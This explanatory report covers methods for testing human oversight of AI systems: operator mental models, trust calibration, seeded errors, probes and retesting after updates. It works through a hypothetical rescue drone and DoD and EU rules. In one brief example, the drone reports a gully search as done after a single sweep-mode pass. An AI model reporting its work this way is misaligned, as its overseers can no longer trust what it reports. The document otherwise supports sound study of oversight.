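Researchers who don't sell an agent have studied the reasons more closely, but with far fewer people. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed another 99. These developers planned carefully, kept control of the design, and used their own expertise to check what the agents produced. This suggests that some users supervise agents well. However, people who are proud of their standards may be more willing to take part in such a study, and anyone is likely to check more carefully when a researcher is watching.

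A company with millions of logged approvals can see what users clicked, and researchers can ask 13 participants what they were thinking, but neither kind of evidence settles how much users understand. It would help to combine the two by interrupting a small random sample of approvals with a question such as "Which files will this change?" and checking the answer against what the agent then did. The sample has to be small, or users will start reading requests in case a question follows.

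If the rescue team's coordinator approves 60 of the agent's actions in an afternoon, a colleague could question her right after three of them, chosen at random, instead of waiting until the search is over. How long she took to approve each action might also help show whether she read the reasons for it. Half a second is too short to read a page of reasons, but a two-minute pause could mean careful thought or a radio call.

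## Combining the methods in one test programme

A log can show that the coordinator took two minutes to approve an action, but testers have to ask her what she was doing in that time. To get both kinds of evidence about the same decision, they have to plan the log, the questions and the ratings together.

The fullest published scheme for combining these methods comes from the US Department of Defense. In 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office produced a framework for testing how people work with AI systems, which the department summarises in its February 2025 guidebook for test teams. The framework covers 13 concepts and recommends an action for each. It arranges them by the stages of a military model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide and act).

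| Stage | Concept | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Assess what operators believe about the system and how well this lets them predict it |
| | Awareness of limits | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limitations |
| | Situation awareness | Use measures beyond self-report |
| | Accuracy of information | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with what operators need |
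| | Usefulness of information | Test whether it helps operators complete their tasks |
| | Clarity of information | Measure whether operators understand it during realistic peaks of workload |
| | Explanations | Measure their effect on decisions and on the mission |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| | Emergence (unplanned behaviour that arises when people and machines interact) | Run unscripted exercises and follow up anything unexpected |
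| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safe limits |
| Act | Division of work | Evaluate the developer's written plan of who does what |
| | Usability | Evaluate each part early and the whole system later |
| | Training | Assess it on typical operators, not on engineers or hand-picked crews |

Under the framework, testers judge a mental model partly by the predictions it supports. A rescue volunteer might believe that the drone speeds up late in a flight because its motors overheat. Her theory is wrong, but it may still lead her to expect sweep mode at about the right time. On a cold day with a weak battery, her prediction will be wrong, so testers need to ask for predictions in unusual conditions too. Awareness of limits has its own row because an operator can predict a drone's routine behaviour well and still not know that it misses people in white jackets on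 snow.

The guidebook advises testers to commit to the better measures of situation awareness only if they will have adequate resources. Freezing a search to ask the operator questions takes a simulator, an answer key and many repetitions. A team that promises this without the money may end up with only a self-rating form.

The guidebook's account of trust needs some care because it defines trust as a belief but calls it calibrated when the operator's reliance matches the system's performance. By that test, an overloaded operator who distrusts an excellent drone but accepts all its flags would count as having calibrated trust.

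In the framework, usability means a tool's fitness for a task, which consists of usefulness and ease of use. When a system acts by itself, testers also have to check that its actions match what the operator intended. Suppose an operator orders a search of the north gully, and the drone crosses it once in sweep mode and reports the search as done. The order was easy to give and the report was easy to read, but the drone did not search the gully the way she intended.

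### Linking the measures to people and outcomes

The framework uses behavioural tests, surveys and interviews, which are much more useful if testers can link all three to the same person. Suppose six operators rate their trust in flags under trees at 6 out of 7 and accept 2 of 14 false flags there, while another six rate it at 2 and accept 12. Every operator's behaviour is the opposite of what the rating suggests, and the team would want to know why. But the group averages, 4 out of 7 and 7 out of 14, would look like moderate trust and moderate reliance.

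The simplest way to keep the link is to give each event its own line in a shared record. The line contains the operator's code number, the software version, the terrain, what the drone did, whether it was right, what the operator did and how she answered any probe. Ratings apply to the whole search, so testers attach them to every event in it. Testers also need to record the outcome of the search, such as how long the simulated walker waited for help and how many hours ground parties spent on false flags.

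Outcomes show which problems deserve attention. According to the guidebook, conditions that affect the system also affect its user, and factors that affect the user change how the whole system performs. Fog, for example, makes the drone's pictures worse and also harder for an operator to judge. If searches take an hour longer in fog, the linked record can show whether the drone flagged fewer people or operators sent more parties to boulders. A better display is likely to help only with the second problem.

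### A test day for the search drone

The rescue team could test one operator in a day, using a simulator. Each search contains 40 flags from the drone, and their accuracy matches its record, with 18 of the 20 flags over moor genuine and 6 of the 20 under trees. Two of the searches also contain two seeded errors each: sweep pictures labelled as high-resolution, and a route that skips the gully after a radio message has reported the walker there.

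| Time | What the operator does | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Takes the same training as any new operator | What the training covered |
| 10:00 | Takes an hour's break, then rates her trust in the drone | Her expectations before use |
| 11:10 | Answers questions about modes, commands and the limits covered in training | Her answers, word for word |
| 11:30 | Search A: normal pace, no seeded errors | Every action, answers to probes, trust afterwards |
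| 13:15 | Search B: normal pace, seeded errors | The same |
| 14:15 | Search C: flags arrive in large bursts, seeded errors | The same |
| 15:15 | Rates the workload of the last search and the usability of the system | Both scores |
| 15:30 | Predicts what the drone will do with 40 new images | Results for the drone's successes and mistakes separately |
| 16:00 | Watches a replay and explains her decisions | Her reasons, then her reaction to the log |

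The team orders the tests largely to keep operators from guessing where the errors are. The knowledge test comes before the searches because the team wants to know what the training taught the operator, and she may also learn the drone's rules from flying it. The test must not include a question such as "Can the drone label its pictures wrongly?", since anyone who has just answered that will check the labels. The team saves such questions for the interview. The prediction task also comes late, because the drone gets half of its images wrong, and an operator who has just seen 20 mistakes would judge an hour of flags differently.

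Search A gives the operator some ordinary experience before the first seeded error. Half the volunteers should do search C before search B. Otherwise the team won't be able to tell whether people did worse in C because of the bursts or because it came at the end of a long afternoon.

The testers freeze each search twice to ask the operator probe questions. A question about the mode just before a mislabelled picture would prompt her to look at the label, so they ask only after she has caught or missed the error. They also freeze the search at uneventful moments, or she will learn to take a freeze as a sign that she has just overlooked something.

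During the searches, ground parties radio the operator to report whether they found a person or a boulder, as they would on the mountain. Nobody tells her about the flags she wrongly rejected or the seeded errors she missed, because in a real search she would not hear about those for hours, if ever.

She rates her trust straight after each search, separately for moor and trees, while she still remembers it. The usability and workload forms come before the prediction task, since doing badly on 40 images might make her think worse of the display. The interview comes last because it goes over her mistakes. At the end the testers explain every seeded error, so that she doesn't leave with false beliefs about the real drone, and ask her not to discuss them with colleagues who haven't taken the test yet.

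The team would still have to add flights on the mountain, with wind and cold hands, and bring the same volunteers back later in the season.

### From a result to a remedy

Suppose the test day gives these results for Ana and Ben, whose questionnaires appeared earlier, and for a third operator, Cora. In the prediction task, the tester tells the operator whether each image contains a person, so the result doesn't depend on the operator's eyesight. An operator who assumes the drone is always right will predict none of its 20 mistakes, and one who guesses at random will predict about ten.

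| | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in flags under trees, 1–7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Drone's mistakes predicted, out of 20 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| False flags under trees accepted at normal pace, out of 14 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| False flags under trees accepted in bursts, out of 14 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Ben trusts the drone under trees but can't predict its mistakes there. In the interview he says that the drone detects body heat, so branches make no difference. He got this idea from the words "heat source" under the flagged images. The team now knows which false belief to correct, and the remedy depends on how many operators share it. If only Ben does, he can spend an hour judging real flags from woodland, finding out after each one whether it was right. If eight of the twelve operators share it, the display is causing the mistake. The designers could then replace "heat source" with "warm spot, could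 be rock" and add that only three in ten flags under trees are right.

Cora predicts the drone's mistakes better than anyone and still accepts most of them when flags arrive in bursts. Ben's training would not help her. She needs fewer flags at a time, a second operator, or a queue that shows flags over open moor first and holds the doubtful ones until she has time to look. A tester who had only the acceptance rates from the busy search, 12 and 10 out of 14, would have recommended the same remedy for both operators.

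After the change, the team has to repeat the test with new images and look at genuine flags as well as false ones. Searches B and C together have 12 genuine flags under trees. If Ben accepts 8 false flags instead of 23, but also accepts only 5 genuine ones instead of 12, he has mostly learned to reject any flag in the woods, and some walkers will wait longer for help.

### What to test early, and what needs realistic conditions

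Military testers distinguish developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system, from operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, explains that developmental testing helps engineers with the design and verifies technical specifications. It includes tests of single components. Operational testing focuses on tactics and how people will use the system.

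The guidebook recommends putting AI systems in front of operators early and often, beginning with mock-ups. A rescue team can settle many questions before the drone flies, such as whether people notice a mode change and whether they understand the word SWEEP. Meanwhile, the engineers can run the image classifier alone over thousands of pictures and measure how often it is right on each kind of ground. The testers need those figures to build realistic searches.

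Some results are meaningful only under realistic workload, which is why the guidebook assigns the clarity of information to operational testing. An operator who reads a shaded map correctly in a quiet room may ignore it when three parties are calling on the radio. Testing for emergence also requires realistic conditions, because nobody can script it. In an unscripted exercise, testers might find that operators have started rejecting flags to make the drone circle back for a better picture, which no designer had intended.

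The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, even when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. Testers must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The manual requires an independent set of test data that testers do not share with the developers. The rescue team can similarly keep some seeded errors and images that neither the engineers nor the trainers have seen.

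### What to repeat after an update

Like the medical software described earlier, an updated drone can find more people overall but miss some that the old version found. Suppose the old drone found 70 of 100 volunteers hidden on a hillside and the new version finds 80. If 58 volunteers are in both groups, the new drone finds 22 that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one found. An operator experienced with the old drone has learned that she doesn't need to check the kind of place where those 12 were hiding.

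The team can save effort by choosing the tests to fit the change:

| What has changed | What to repeat | What can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Image model, with the same screen | Run the drone alone on each kind of ground; then test prediction and reliance wherever its mistakes have changed | Usability of the controls |
| Display, with the same model | Signal inventory, usability session, probes, seeded errors | Tests of the drone alone |
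| A new mode, or a new action the system can take | Inventory, training, knowledge test and every task that involves the new behaviour | Unrelated tasks |
| Terrain or season | Run the drone alone there; then test trust and reliance | Knowledge of modes and commands |
| Nothing, for six months | A few seeded errors during training flights | The rest |

The last row allows for changes in the operators. The guidebook warns that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, so it recommends evaluating both the operators and the system after the system enters service. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that traditional human factors methods need adapting for AI systems that require monitoring throughout their use.

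The manual requires a plan for monitoring the system in service, with criteria that trigger further tests. Test plans must also state when and how often the model is trained, including any training during the test. If the rescue drone's model were updated with data from search A before searches B and C, the later searches would test a different version of the system.

Deciding which updates are large enough to matter is harder. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule is sensible for cosmetic changes such as new paint, but when the model changes, testers have to run the old and new versions on the same cases to find out whether the pattern of mistakes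 has changed. The memorandum concerns safety reviews rather than operator tests, but the same difficulty applies to any rule that exempts minor updates.

### What the rules require and leave open

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. One way to achieve this is to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

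The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* called for "traceable" feedback but did not include the example about who performs which action. The example is an improvement for testers because they can check it. They could, for instance, have asked Patriot officers what the system would do after an order to ready the launchers. The current directive also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated copy that this wording is new and links it to the difficulty of explaining systems based on deep learning.

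The clause on interfaces doesn't define "readily understandable" or "transparent". A tester has to decide how many operators must understand the display, how soon after training, and how busy they should be at the time. It also isn't always clear which weapons the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

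The policy may also have changed. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says that a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That period ended in early September, so anyone writing a test plan should check which version is in force. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version, adds that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. An operator who only monitors makes few recorded choices, so testers would need many more seeded errors and probes to tell whether she is paying attention.

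The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers civilian systems and excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 13 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system.

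Article 14 also requires that these people be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. A company could try to show this with a training slide and a quiz. Ben would pass the quiz, since he has surely heard that people over-rely on machines, but he would still accept 23 of 28 false flags. Testing with seeded errors gives much better evidence of whether oversight works, but the article doesn't require it.

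These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses include dispatching emergency services, so the earlier date could matter to a team whose agent decides where to send ground parties first.

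The directive's clause on interfaces and the two articles give no pass mark, and the manual lists what to evaluate but sets no passing score. The AI Act leaves technical detail to European standards, and their slow progress was one of the European Commission's reasons for proposing the delay.

A universal pass mark would be hard to justify, because missing a false flag is less serious than shooting down an airliner. Checking it would also take many operators. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of all operators would catch a mislabelled picture, the drone's manufacturer would need 29 operators in a row to catch it, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If it tests twelve operators and all of them catch it, the manufacturer can claim with the same confidence only that at least about 78 per cent would. A team can at least write down its own standard before the test, and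 how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### What the methods still lack

Officials acknowledge that some tools are missing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, states that its models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature". According to the February guidebook, the 2024 framework has no ready-made measurements for explanations or emergence and calls for new survey scales for several other concepts. Test pilots also have no rating scale designed for aircraft with AI. The National Academies listed attention to how people and AI work together among the areas where the Air Force's testing of AI falls short.

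The manual and guidebooks offer particularly little help with testing an agent built on a language model. The 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, and the February guidebook leaves a fuller discussion of it to a later edition. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover the agent that recommends closing the north gully. The rescue team's drone would fit that guidebook's subject, except that it is civilian. Testers can still use seeded errors and check operators' accounts against the log, but they have to work out for themselves what counts as enough.

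### How much testing is worth the cost

Testing twelve operators for a day each, with two testers present, takes 36 person-days, not counting the time to write scenarios and analyse results. If the drone's software changed every month and the team repeated these test days each time, they would take 432 person-days a year. The guidebook acknowledges that AI systems need more testing than traditional ones and that many programmes lack the time, money or staff for it. It suggests automating tests, which works well for running the drone alone on thousands of images but does little to reduce the time needed from operators.

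Adding measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team compares two equally good displays on 13 independent measures, it has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5 per cent level. The team should therefore choose two or three main measures in advance and use the others to look for explanations.

The full set is useful because a single measure rarely shows what to fix. Ben and Cora looked much the same in the busy search, and the testers needed the prediction task and the calmer search to tell them apart. A smaller set should keep the measures that separate causes like this and can drop those that mainly repeat each other. Three trust questions can replace twelve. The manual lists physiological assessment among its methods, but a rescue team could easily leave out the sensors, because there is little evidence that they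 measure trust.

A reasonable compromise is to run the full-day test before the drone enters service and after any change to what it can do by itself. For a routine update, the engineers first run the new version alone. The operators then spend 90 minutes on a short prediction task, one busy search with seeded errors, three trust questions and a brief interview. With two testers, this takes about seven person-days for the whole team. This shorter test could miss a problem that appears only in calm conditions or after long use, so an operator who does badly should return for the full-day test before the team decides whether to retrain her or change the display.
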